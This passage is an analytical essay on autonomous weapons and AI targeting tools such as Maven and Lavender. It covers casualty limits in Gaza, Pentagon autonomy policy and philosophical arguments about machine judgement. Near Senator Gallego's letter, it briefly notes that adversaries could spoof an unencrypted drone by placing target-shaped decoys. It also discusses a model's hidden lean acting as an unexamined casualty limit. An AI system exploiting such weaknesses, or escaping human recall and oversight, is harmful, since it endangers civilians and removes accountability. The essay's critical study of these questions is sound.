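The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, holding that a system is under meaningful control only if it responds to the moral reasons that matter in the situation. Wood replies with the example of a thermostat. Suppose a colleague with a medical condition is coming to his office and will fall ill if the room is cold. The thermostat cannot detect this and keeps the room cold. Wood argues that the thermostat is still under his control, and that if the colleague falls ill, Wood is at fault for forgetting. Similarly, a man who fires blindly into the air controls his gun and is using it criminally.

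Wood's argument is persuasive about who is responsible for an attack. Applied to Zaporizhzhia, it makes the people who chose the petrol station and the tanks responsible for what followed, and they could not blame the software. It is much less helpful in deciding whether they were permitted to send the drone. On Wood's account, somebody who releases a well-understood weapon into a crowded street has meaningful human control over it but uses that control terribly. He accepts this, and says that his argument should not necessarily be taken as a case for such weapons. But many people who demand meaningful control want somebody to have considered the people who are actually there when the weapon strikes, as well as somebody to hold responsible.

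Wood's position also assumes that states and soldiers act in good faith, that the people deploying a weapon understand it, and that the weapon doesn't keep learning in the field. If the Ukrainian officials are right about the targets, the Zaporizhzhia attack fails the first of these conditions.

Wood claims that decision-support systems such as Maven may threaten human judgement more than autonomous weapons do. Someone planning an autonomous attack has to think beforehand about the area, the likely bystanders and the weapon's weaknesses, whereas someone reading a ranked list of targets sees the machine's answer first and tends to defer to it. He calls autonomous weapons "will-extending" and decision-support systems "will-offloading". The reports of misplaced trust in Maven before the Minab strike fit his description. But a planner can also unthinkingly send an autonomous drone to an area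 that other software recommended, and Wood grants that a well-designed decision-support system can improve its user's judgement. How much judgement people exercise therefore seems to depend more on how they work than on which kind of system they use.

### Guns that defend a ship

Wood's argument is strongest for defensive weapons. A ship's automatic gun uses radar to find an approaching object, calculates from its speed and course whether it will hit the ship, and fires. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last 6 kilometres in 20 seconds, which leaves little time for anyone to approve each burst. The crew use their judgement when they switch the gun to automatic. Wood notes that such anti-missile systems, and similar ones that protect vehicles, often run with no human in or on the loop, and that militaries have used some autonomous systems for decades.

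This delegation is easy to accept, because hardly anything that flies straight at a warship at such speed is harmless, and the target is usually a machine with nobody in it. Even so, judgement made in advance can fail when an assumption that seemed safe, such as that nothing friendly would look like a missile, turns out to be wrong. In 2003 an American Patriot air defence battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members.

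Small drones weaken the case a little further. They fly slowly, and a defender may have to shoot at them over a town, where bullets and debris can fall on people. A subcommittee draft of the U.S. House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* includes a section on standards for autonomous weapons that protect against small drones.

### What a last look is worth on a city street

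Conditions on a street, unlike those in the sky around a warship, may change between a drone's launch and its arrival. Suppose that planners want to destroy an army fuel tank, which they have identified with certainty. It is a lawful target, and destroying it is worth 10 on the scale used earlier for the commander. There is a 20 per cent chance that people will be standing beside it when the drone arrives, and the harm will be 30 if they are. Launching is then worth 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4, so planners who judge beforehand will launch.

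Suppose that a person or a machine can look just before impact and call off the strike if people are there. The strike then goes ahead four times out of five, so the operation's expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8, double what it was without the look. More generally, if r is the chance that people will be present, h the harm if they are, and B the benefit of the strike, the look adds r(h − B) to the expected value whenever h is greater than B.

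The same formula shows why nobody asks for a last look at an incoming missile. Suppose saving the ship is worth 200, shooting down an airliner does a harm of 300, and there is one chance in a thousand that the object is an airliner. A last look then adds 0.001 × (300 − 200) = 0.1. If pausing to look gave the missile even a 1 per cent chance of getting through, the expected loss would be about 0.01 × 200 = 2.

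Wood's answer for the street would be to choose a better time. If the planners strike at three in the morning and the chance of bystanders falls to 1 per cent, the last look adds only 0.2. Choosing the time takes judgement and protects people, but the estimate has to hold for as long as the weapon is in the air. A shell lands within a minute or so. A drone that flies 30 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 minutes, or longer if it then has to search, and a queue can form at a petrol station in that time.

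The legal duty to call off an attack when circumstances change applies only where doing so is feasible. It has little effect here, because a drone without an antenna can't send information to its operators or receive their orders. Artillery crews can't recall a shell either, but this drone's designers helped determine what was feasible when they left out the radio, which made the drone harder to jam and impossible to recall.

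Software could make the final check before a strike. Some experts quoted by Kramer argue that weapons should one day be required to carry AI, because bombs and shells fall without detecting what they will hit. A drone that turned away whenever it detected a person within 20 metres would be safer for civilians than an artillery shell aimed at the same tank, which is a serious argument for putting more software into weapons. But the rule is crude, since it would also protect soldiers filling a truck from the tank and would miss a family behind a thin wall. A commander would soon want exceptions, and someone would have to decide how much harm is acceptable in each case.

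### The report from Chasiv Yar

A Ukrainian test two years before the Zaporizhzhia attack may have gone further. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a claim, published in June, that Ukrainian forces sent ten drones against Russian soldiers near the contested eastern town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. In a setting called "Terminator mode", the drones reportedly cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed soldiers without a human taking part in the final decision.

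The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer who may have a commercial interest in presenting such drones as capable. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the claim, and officially fields no weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. However, the former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that Ukraine is testing drones that choose their own targets in Crimea. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

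If the report is true, the software was choosing among people, which is harder than choosing among propane tanks because a soldier can surrender. Recognising his uniform is not enough to establish that he may be attacked. Small Wars Journal also warns that weapons without a data link may leave no video feed or operator's log, which makes it hard to check afterwards what happened. The Zaporizhzhia drone was a partial exception, but only because the Russians had left its computer unencrypted.

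### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

American policy would conditionally allow a weapon that selects its own targets. The Pentagon's directive on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate" human judgement but not human approval of each target. A commander can exercise that judgement when deciding to launch the weapon in a given place, for a given time, against a given kind of target, which is close to Wood's policy loop. As Wood quotes it, the directive also requires that trained operators can readily understand the weapon, see its status, and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. When the Pentagon reissued the directive in 2023, Breaking Defense quoted a description of it as "not a major policy change" and as banning no particular weapon.

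The first version of the directive, from 2012, aimed to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", according to the Federation of American Scientists. That aim is sensible but doesn't cover a drone that hits the civilian tank its operators meant it to hit. For such cases, the directive relies on commanders obeying the law of war and senior officials reviewing weapons. The new version set up a working group to help with those reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the reviews are, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have been through them, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate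 response to the ethical and legal concerns that autonomous weapons raise.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never been on a fixed revision cycle. CSIS also argues for a wider definition of an autonomous weapon that would treat the chain of steps from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon in its own right. That might bring systems like Maven under the same rules as drones.

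The president's instructions call for faster adoption of AI and for removing "unnecessary barriers", but they also call for systems that respect the chain of command, and they keep commanders responsible. The memorandum defines that chain as a succession of individuals, which seems to exclude programs. It does not use the phrase "human judgment", but it requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action". A drone without a radio meets that standard only if correcting the next launch counts as corrective action.

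The deadline was 3 September, but no revised directive had become public by early December. It is therefore uncertain whether the Pentagon has issued one and, if so, whether it keeps the word "appropriate". *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) does not mention a new version, although it describes an internal memo of 30 November about the weapons the directive would govern. The memo sets out plans for a single headquarters for the military's drones, which is to begin operating by October 2027.

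Congress may settle part of the question first. The day before the president signed his memorandum, Senator Kelly introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026), a bill to set requirements for human judgement when autonomous weapons use force. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft defence bill would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop such weapons, and that the weapons record how they selected their targets. A drone built like those in Zaporizhzhia could hardly comply, since nobody can supervise or stop it after launch.

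A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) raised a more practical worry in a letter asking the Pentagon how it would stop adversaries from manipulating autonomous weapons into causing friendly fire or harming civilians. The Zaporizhzhia wreckage suggests one way they could do this. Anyone who recovers an unencrypted drone can learn what it is designed to target, then place something of the same shape where they want the next drone to strike.

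## The Jabalia airstrike: a located commander and the people around him

On 31 October 2023 Israeli aircraft bombed the Jabalia refugee camp in northern Gaza to kill Ibrahim Biari, who commanded Hamas's battalion there. Israel had been at war in Gaza since 7 October, when Hamas-led fighters killed up to 1,200 people in Israel and took roughly 250 hostages. The central factual claim behind the Jabalia strike was reportedly true, whereas the officers at Minab had relied on a false record.

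The New York Times reported in 2025 that Israeli intelligence could not find Biari until officers used an AI-assisted audio tool. The tool analysed his intercepted phone calls and gave an approximate location for where they were made. Nothing in the report suggests that the tool estimated how many people lived around him or recommended an attack. Israel announced his death on the day of the strike. Hamas denied that any of its leaders had been in the camp, though it had an obvious motive to deny it.

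Airwars (2023), a London group that monitors civilian casualties, estimates that the strike killed 126 to 143 civilians, including 69 children, and 12 to 24 fighters. The lower civilian figure is cautious because Airwars added only two people to it when a source said just that a man had died with "his whole family", and left out 120 people whom Hamas officials still listed as missing two days later. The figure for fighters is much less certain, since Airwars chose that range to reflect Israeli statements that "dozens" had died.

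Israel's military had given no civilian count when Airwars made its assessment. On the day of the attack, a military spokesman, Richard Hecht, told CNN that Biari had been hiding among civilians and that Israel had been telling civilians for days to move south. When the interviewer pressed him about the refugees in the camp, he called it "the tragedy of war". Another spokesman said that the main strike had hit between buildings, and that the buildings fell because Hamas's tunnels collapsed beneath them. The UN human rights office said the strikes might be disproportionate attacks that could amount to war crimes.

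Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, reports that senior commanders occasionally approved killing a handful of Hamas leaders in strikes that would each endanger more than 100 civilians. Four officers involved in choosing targets described these approvals, and three of them named Biari as one of the targets. If the officers are right, those who approved the strike already expected deaths on about this scale, so better information would not have saved the people in the camp.

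### Estimating harm, estimating advantage and judging excess

To apply the rule of proportionality, officers estimate an attack's likely harm to civilians and its military advantage, then judge whether the harm would be excessive in relation to the advantage. The legal test is based on what they could have known beforehand, as Israel's military (the IDF) correctly argues in its own defence. The death toll at Jabalia is evidence of what the planners should have expected, but it doesn't by itself prove that they broke the rule. If they expected that the ground might collapse, showing that they didn't intend it wouldn't help their defence.

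Estimating harm is a factual matter, though a difficult one. The American military has a written procedure for it, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). When Israeli officers were most careful, they hacked a target's phone to hear who was near him, or traced the phones of everyone known to have lived in the building, which could take more than an hour. Early in the war, according to Kingsley, they often used a much cruder model. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, compared phone use in each with its pre-war level, and assumed that every building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. If 40 people had lived in a building and a quarter of the sector's phones were still active, the model estimated that 10 people were inside.

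On 16 November 2023 Israel hit a house in Gaza City where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. The military said it was aiming at a tunnel. Two surviving brothers said that 52 people were in the house because relatives had moved in, and that at least 42 of them died. The model multiplies the number of pre-war residents by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who remain, so its estimate could not have exceeded 16, and would have been only a few people because most residents had left. More surveillance or better software could correct a mistake of this kind.

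The estimate of military advantage is partly factual too. Officers can find out which units Biari commanded and whether he had a capable deputy. How his battalion would fight without him is a prediction, and nobody can observe how the war would have gone if he had lived. The military's announcement, which 5 Towns Central carried, said that the strike had damaged Hamas's command and control in the area and called Biari one of the leaders responsible for the attack of 7 October. Responsibility for that attack may be a reason to think he would lead another, but punishing him for it is not a military advantage.

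No instrument helps with the last step, deciding whether more than 100 civilian deaths were too many for what the strike would achieve.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Strikes on junior fighters reportedly received far less individual attention than the one on Biari. Intelligence officers had to find tens of thousands of low-ranking militants, so they used software. Besides the Gospel, which marks buildings, they had a system called Lavender that marks people, according to *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 that draws on accounts from six intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender learned the habits of known militants, such as whom they called, from surveillance data. It then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Islamic Jihad, they said.

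At its peak Lavender marked about 37,000 people. Officers checked several hundred of its results by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then reportedly let units act on Lavender's lists with little further checking. One officer told Abraham that when targets ran short, they lowered the rating a man needed before they could attack him. In the threshold formula, this meant accepting a lower p although the stakes for bystanders had not changed.

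Somebody also had to approve the expected civilian deaths before a strike. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an earlier investigation from November 2023, describes target files that each included an estimate of how many civilians an attack would kill. A general directive set the number that officers could accept. One source said that under "Collateral Damage 5", officers could strike every target whose file showed five deaths or fewer.

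Abraham's sources put the limit on civilian deaths for killing a junior militant at 15 or 20 in the first weeks of the war. One said it dropped to five for a time and then rose again. Kingsley found an order, issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October, that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, even when the target was a fighter of the lowest rank. The limits were far higher for senior militants. A source told +972 Magazine that the army accepted about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, who commanded a Hamas brigade. "We had a calculation," another said, with different figures for brigade and battalion commanders.

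| Target | Civilian deaths that officers could reportedly risk |
|---|---|
| Junior fighter, first weeks of the war | 15 or 20, for a time 5 |
| Junior fighter posing no imminent threat, from 5 November 2023 | 10, or more with special permission |
| Biari, a battalion commander | More than 100, with senior approval |
| Nofal, a brigade commander | About 300 |

The IDF denies much of this. It told the Guardian that it has no AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom officers may attack. It also said that analysts must verify each target independently and that it assesses military advantage and civilian harm for each target. Abraham's sources, however, recall no such case-by-case assessment for junior targets.

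The evidence for the casualty limits is stronger than the evidence about Lavender. Kingsley's team reviewed dozens of military records, checked the orders with officers who knew them, and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. Given a summary of the findings, the military acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October but maintained that its methods were lawful. The same reporters found that units used Lavender differently. Some confirmed a man as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role, while three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military told the reporters that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the London defence institute RUSI, concludes that the military seems to have used its AI tools more for speed than for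 accuracy.

### Many strikes settled by one number

Suppose analysts have found a battalion commander asleep in an apartment block and estimate that bombing it will kill 20 of his neighbours, and nobody doubts either finding. If the limit on civilian deaths for a commander of his rank is 15, the officer on duty must hold fire or ask a superior, but if it is 100, she may order the strike. The facts are the same in both cases. What she may do depends on a limit that somebody else chose, perhaps weeks earlier, without knowing anything about these neighbours.

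An officer who only checks whether 20 is below the limit is applying a fixed rule. A program could do this for her without changing anything morally important, because whoever set the limit already did the weighing.

Because one limit governs so many strikes, a small change in it can have a large effect. Suppose a list has 1,000 junior fighters. Attacking 500 of them would kill 5 civilians per fighter, another 300 would kill 12 per fighter, and the remaining 200 would kill 20 per fighter.

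| Limit per strike | Strikes allowed | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 2,500 |
| 15 | 800 | 6,100 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 10,100 |

Raising the limit by only five, from 15 to 20, adds 4,000 deaths on this list to target 200 junior fighters.

The people who set the limit can also underestimate how many civilian deaths it allows for each militant killed. If Lavender is right nine times in ten, ten strikes that each kill 15 bystanders will kill 9 militants, 150 bystanders and one man whom the software marked by mistake. That is nearly 17 civilians for each militant, even if every target is at home when the bomb lands. The limit also applies to the estimated number of bystanders, so how well it protects people depends on how accurate the estimate is. Under the crude phone model, a strike on the Malaka house could have met even a fairly strict limit.

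A flat limit for a whole class of targets also fits poorly with proportionality, which is judged one attack at a time. The same limit would apply to a fighter who aims rockets and one who cooks for the battalion. In principle officers could still decline strikes that fell below the limit, but limits like this can become goals. On 8 October the high command allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, a limit officials described as a precaution. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told Kingsley that officers might read it as a quota. The command dropped the daily limit two days after setting it and did not replace it.

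People chose these numbers in the days after a massacre. A senior officer told Kingsley that the leadership believed Israel's existence was at stake. One of +972's sources thought the policy was so permissive that it "had an element of revenge". Another source, a senior officer who had lost people on 7 October, told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. "The machine did it coldly," he said. His argument is reasonable for identifying militants, a task in which grief might well distort a soldier's judgement. But using a machine for that task did not change the casualty limit, which shaken people had already set.

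### Lives and advantage without a common measure

If the problem is that angry people chose bad numbers, calmer people might choose better ones. But the earlier doubt about the threshold formula was that lives and military advantage may have no common measure, and in that case no correct number exists. Philosophers call such values incommensurable, and there is an argument that some values are.

Suppose an officer has thought hard about the sleeping commander and his 20 neighbours, and cannot say that either striking or holding fire is better. The options are not exactly equal in value either, because if they were, any small advantage added to one would make it the better choice. Learning that the strike would also destroy a useful radio would hardly settle the question for her.

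Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. So if her view is right, no pair of numbers can represent the two options, and a formula that compares their values will misdescribe them. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that two options are incommensurable when neither is better and a small improvement to one still doesn't make it better than the other.

A decent reply is that the officer may simply be unsure which option is better, and the radio makes too little difference to settle it. Someone unsure which of two distant mountains is taller would stay unsure after learning that one has a flagpole on top, even though both mountains have definite heights. The argument can't rule this out. But a surveyor could measure the mountains, while it is hard to say what anyone could measure to settle the officer's question.

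Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to cases between the clear extremes. It would clearly be excessive to kill 300 people to get one lookout, and clearly not excessive to accept one death to stop a man about to release nerve gas in a city. We can rank these cases without a common scale, just as we can tell that a great novel is a greater achievement than a weak limerick without counting anything.

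This suggests that a casualty limit would be better used as the upper edge of the band, so that officers reject every strike above it and weigh every strike below it with care. According to Abraham's sources, once a file on a junior fighter showed 20 or fewer expected civilian deaths, nobody had to weigh the strike further. The American military used similar limits, called non-combatant casualty cut-off values, to decide which strikes a more senior officer had to review. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the war against Islamic State, said that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of Central Command.

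### Why write the number down at all

Commanders weigh civilian lives against military advantage whether or not philosophers think the two are comparable, and they would do so even without written limits. They also do it inconsistently. Gersten said that the American limit on civilian deaths was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. In the campaign against Islamic State, the limits varied with the target's value and the location, and could reach 10 in some areas, according to Forces News.

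The number of civilian deaths Israel itself accepts has moved further. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military quoted by the NZ Herald, says it accepted one civilian death for a high-level target in 2014. That can't have been the whole practice, since Kingsley reports that officers in earlier wars could sometimes risk five deaths, and on rare occasions 10 or more. The increase to more than 100 for Biari is still very large, though the law of proportionality did not change in between.

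An older pair of strikes shows how hard it is to say which figure was right. In 2002 Israel dropped a one-ton bomb on the home of Salah Shehade, who led Hamas's military wing. It killed him, his wife, his daughter and 14 other civilians, and caused an uproar in Israel and abroad. The next year the air force had a chance to hit a meeting of top Hamas leaders, including Mohammed Deif. Partly because of the Shehade strike, it used a bomb a quarter of the size, and the men fled the scene, according to +972 Magazine. Deif was still leading the military wing on 7 October 2023. One could argue from that day that the smaller bomb was a mistake, or that it was right because a larger one would have killed people in the building. The officers in 2003 had no common measure for comparing these outcomes, and there is still none in hindsight.

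Such disagreements are a reason to put the numbers in writing. Sarah Holewinski, then the Washington director of Human Rights Watch, told Defense Daily that cut-off values were "critical" for getting militaries to discuss which casualties are acceptable, because nothing else forces them to. The Pentagon had removed the values from its doctrine by 2018. Critics can now argue about the figure of 20 because an order contains it, which would be much harder with thousands of unrecorded judgements.

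In Gaza this advantage came too late to help anyone. The order was secret until journalists revealed it, more than a year after it took effect. The military also rarely tried to count the civilian dead after its strikes, according to 11 officers who spoke to Kingsley, so even insiders could not tell whether a limit of 20 meant 20 deaths in practice. Outsiders can challenge a limit only if it is public, or at least known to someone independent, while the strikes are still going on.

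### A formula or a machine

The argument from incommensurability applies to any procedure that puts lives and military advantage on one scale and compares the totals, whether a person or a machine carries it out. It is often taken to show that a machine can't make proportionality decisions, but it applies equally to an officer working under "Collateral Damage 5".

Current language models don't need such a procedure. Given a description of the strike on the sleeping commander, a model can write that he has a capable deputy, that he will drive alone to a meeting tomorrow, that the neighbours have had no warning, and that the case for waiting is therefore strong. Nobody has to tell it how many neighbours' deaths a commander's death is worth. The model runs on arithmetic, but the numbers inside it need not be values assigned to lives, just as the voltages in an officer's brain are not the values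 she places on children's lives.

It is harder to tell whether the model's written reasons affect its verdict. It might discuss the deputy at length and then reach the same verdict on a commander who has none. Testers can check by changing one detail at a time. Removing the deputy should sometimes change the verdict, but renaming the street never should. They can also raise the expected deaths step by step for commanders of different importance. If the verdict always changes at 18 deaths, whoever the target is, the model is in effect applying a casualty limit that nobody set. Some officers would probably do badly on the same test.

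Incommensurability rules out deciding by formula, but it does not obviously rule out a machine that weighs reasons. It does weaken the usual argument for letting the machine decide, which is that it would be more accurate. If two careful judges can reach opposite verdicts on a borderline case without either being mistaken, there is no correct answer to score a decision against. Tests could show that a model handles clear cases well and responds to the right considerations in borderline ones, but not that its choice in a borderline case was right. That leaves the question of who is entitled to choose. An army can at least partly explain why an officer is, because it appointed the officer and a court can question them.

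That question matters more when one model decides many cases. Suppose that a war involves 1,000 borderline strikes, each of which would kill 20 civilians. If 1,000 officers decide one case each and split evenly, 10,000 civilians will die. If one model decides every case and consistently favours striking, 20,000 will die, and if it consistently favours holding back, none will die in these strikes. The model's lean would have the effect of a casualty limit. It might come from training that no commander had examined, or from a line in its instructions about how much the war matters. Such a line could loosen the rules as much as the order of 7 October did, but journalists would have no casualty figure to find.

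## The Afghan girl: a lawful target whom soldiers did not shoot

At Jabalia, the hard question was how many bystanders could die for one target. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) describes a case with no bystanders, in which the only person in the soldiers' sights was a small girl helping their enemy.

Paul Scharre, who later worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, was then serving with an Army Ranger sniper team on an Afghan mountaintop near the Pakistani border. The team had moved in at night to watch for Taliban fighters crossing it. There was little cover, and after sunrise it was clear that people in a nearby village knew the soldiers were there. The soldiers expected fighters to come up and attack them, Freethink reports. Instead, a girl of about five or six came out with two goats and walked in a long circle around them, looking at them. She had a radio and was reporting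 their position. Taliban fighters arrived soon after she left, and the gunfight brought out the whole village, so the team had to leave.

Accounts differ on when the soldiers understood what she was doing. Scharre said in a talk that they realised later, while Drone Wars' *Book review*, which dates the episode to 2004, says they realised as she circled. A soldier who sees only a girl with goats has no reason to shoot her, so the better evidence is a conversation the team had afterwards, when they all knew about the radio. Nobody brought up shooting the girl when they discussed what to do if it happened again. They thought they might catch the person and search for a radio, to learn whether they had already been given away or still had a couple of hours.

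Scharre believes that the law of war would have allowed the soldiers to shoot the girl, but that shooting her would still have been wrong. He adds that a machine programmed to comply with the law would have killed her.

### Would it have been legal?

Scharre points out that the law sets no minimum age for combatants and that whether someone is a lawful target depends on what they do. The girl was scouting for the enemy. Strictly, she was a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting, so she would regain her protection from attack as soon as she stopped.

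The ICRC's guidance on such civilians partly supports him. They lose protection while they do something that is likely to directly harm one side's military operations and is designed to help the other side. This includes passing tactical intelligence to attacking troops, or acting as one of several lookouts in an ambush, even if the ambush would have worked without that lookout. It applies even to civilians who are forced to take part, and children too young to be lawfully recruited may also lose protection. In *Targeting Child Soldiers*, Pack (2016) surveyed the law and likewise found that armies may target children who take part in hostilities as they would adults. However, *L’attaque directe d’enfants-soldats en droit international humanitaire* (2018) describes international law as largely silent on the matter, and discusses a 2017 Canadian military doctrine that is said to be the first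 on child soldiers.

Mégret, in *Targeting Child Soldiers*, is dissatisfied with the common answer that killing child soldiers is legal but immoral, and thinks the law itself could be improved. He proposes that armies treat children in uniform much like civilians and attack them only while they are taking part in hostilities. This rule would protect child recruits training in a camp, but it would not have protected the girl, who was taking part in hostilities at the time.

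The ICRC's guidance also gives reason to doubt that shooting the girl would have been lawful. People who are totally unaware of the role they are playing, such as a driver who doesn't know that his cargo is a bomb, keep their protection. A five-year-old whom adults have sent out with a radio may be in a similar position, and in case of doubt soldiers must presume that a person is protected. The ICRC also says that losing protection does not give the other side "a legal entitlement to kill such persons without further considerations", and that force must not exceed what a legitimate military purpose requires. In one of its examples, an unarmed civilian sits in a restaurant and sends targeting information by phone, in an area that the opposing soldiers firmly control. If they can capture him without extra risk, they have no need to kill him. Scharre's team did not control the mountain, but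 the soldiers could probably have caught the girl.

The experts the ICRC consulted disagreed sharply about this part of the guidance. Some insisted that the law does not require soldiers to capture an enemy instead of killing him, but none claimed that soldiers may kill someone when there is manifestly no military need. Scharre's legal claim is therefore defensible but less certain than he makes it sound.

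### Permission is not a reason

The political philosopher Michael Walzer collected similar stories from soldiers' memoirs in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). In the First World War, the poet Robert Graves was looking through a telescopic sight when he saw a German soldier taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to the sergeant beside him, who hit the man. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, did not shoot at an enemy running along a trench and holding up his trousers with both hands, because he saw only a fellow creature. The Italian officer Emilio Lussu had an unsuspecting Austrian in his sights but could not fire after the man lit a cigarette.

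Walzer concludes, with some discomfort, that all these men were legitimate targets and that shooting them would have broken no rule. Even with no legal objection and the facts as clear as they ever get in war, each soldier still had to decide whether to fire. Permission removes an objection to shooting but gives no reason to shoot, just as a driving licence allows its holder to drive to Glasgow but gives no reason to go. One reason to shoot the bather would be that he will be back at his machine gun by evening.

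That is a real reason, and a soldier's restraint may get his own comrades hurt or killed. The case of Scharre's girl is easier than it first appears, because killing her would have gained the team very little. The village already knew about them, and she was already transmitting. In the threshold formula used earlier for the enemy commander, B was close to zero, so giving her life almost any weight would have been enough to spare her.

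The case becomes much harder if the team is well hidden, the girl stumbles on it, she has no radio, and she turns to run home. Marcus Luttrell, the sole survivor of a four-man team of Navy SEALs, wrote that in 2005 his team released some goatherds who had found it in the Afghan mountains. Fighters attacked within hours and killed the other three men. Nobody knows for certain that the goatherds gave the team away. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) mentions the choice between shooting an innocent child and letting the child reveal a secret mission as a standard example in the literature, with strong arguments on both sides. Even if shooting the girl were right in this harder case, it would not be right because the law permits it.

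### "Never shoot children"

If restraint is only a rule missing from the law, engineers can add it. The rule "never shoot children" would have protected the girl, and a computer could follow it as reliably as its sensors could detect age.

But a twelve-year-old may be firing a rifle into a crowd, so the rule needs an exception for children who pose an immediate threat to life. A girl may be walking towards a market in an explosive vest because men are holding her family hostage, which makes her both an immediate threat and a victim. Perhaps soldiers should shoot only if they can't stop her in any other way. They might be able to stop her by running up and cutting the vest off, at grave risk to themselves, so the rule also needs to set how much risk they must accept. The word "immediate" is also hard to apply, since the girl in the hidden team's case threatens nobody for an hour or so but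 might then get them all killed.

The philosopher John McDowell argued in the 1970s that this process has no end because, however subtly someone codifies what a good person would do, there will be cases where applying the code mechanically is plainly wrong and a good person would see this without a rule. Jonathan Dancy goes further and holds that a consideration that favours an action in one case can count against it in another. If I have borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but not if you stole it from a library. A defender of rules can answer that the real rule was always to return things to their rightful owners, and Dancy would then look for a case that defeats the new rule.

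Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) make this the first of two objections to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. One can accept the objection without accepting everything McDowell and Dancy say, because even philosophers who believe in moral rules, from John Stuart Mill onwards, have mostly granted that applying them takes judgement.

The argument is strong against a machine that follows written rules, but it applies much less directly to a system that learns from examples. McDowell thought that people learn to see what matters through their upbringing, and parents don't give their children a complete code either. A model trained on many descriptions of soldiers' decisions might similarly respond well to a situation that no rule covers, and a current language model, told about Scharre's girl, would almost certainly advise holding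 fire. The model is still a program, so its numbers arguably amount to a rule of some kind, but not the kind that McDowell and Dancy discuss. They deny that anyone can state morality in rules that a person could apply without already having good judgement, and nobody can read the model's billions of numbers.

A system that learns from examples is harder to check than a written rule, because testers can only try it on cases they have thought of, whereas a lawyer can read the rule and notice a missing exception before anyone dies. The system would also need good examples of restraint, which are scarce. Armies investigate some of the shots that soldiers fire, but they rarely document decisions not to shoot, and we know about the girl only because Scharre described the case in a book.

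### Killing for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues' second objection would apply even to a machine that always chose correctly. A soldier might enlist because he hates the enemy's race, and enjoy killing, but shoot only lawful targets. A sociopath might obey every rule while being unmoved by any moral reason to do so. Most people would be uneasy about an army that chose to send such men to war, even if they killed exactly the same people as decent soldiers would. The philosophers think this unease is justified, because one should take a life only for the right reasons. To act for a reason, one must have something like a belief about what counts in favour of the act, or at least have it in mind. They argue that a machine does neither, so an army of autonomous weapons is in this respect like an army of sociopaths. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*,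 likewise find it plausible that robots will lack capacities, such as empathy, that people need for moral decisions.

Machines may not always lack reasons, but a more direct reply is that the outcome may matter more than the motive. If soldiers wrongly kill ten civilians in a campaign and machines would have killed four, six more people have died because killing was reserved for those who can act for the right reasons. That would be hard to explain to their families. Purves and colleagues accept much of this. They think the lack of right reasons is always a serious objection, but that it can be outweighed, for instance if machines made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers.

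They acknowledge that their view still has an odd consequence. A landmine that could recognise and spare civilians would face an objection that an ordinary mine would not, because only the first selects whom to kill. They would weigh the selective mine's advantages against this objection. Yet people object to ordinary mines largely because they explode under anyone who steps on them.

Reasons also matter in practice, because they affect what happens in the next case. A soldier who spares the girl because she is a small child will also spare a small boy who has no goats, but software that spares her because it classes anyone near livestock as a herder will not. Testers could expose the difference by removing the goats from the scenario. This would test only whether the system responds to the right features of a situation, which is less than Purves and colleagues ask for, but it may matter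 most to the people the system could target.

### Machines without fear or revenge

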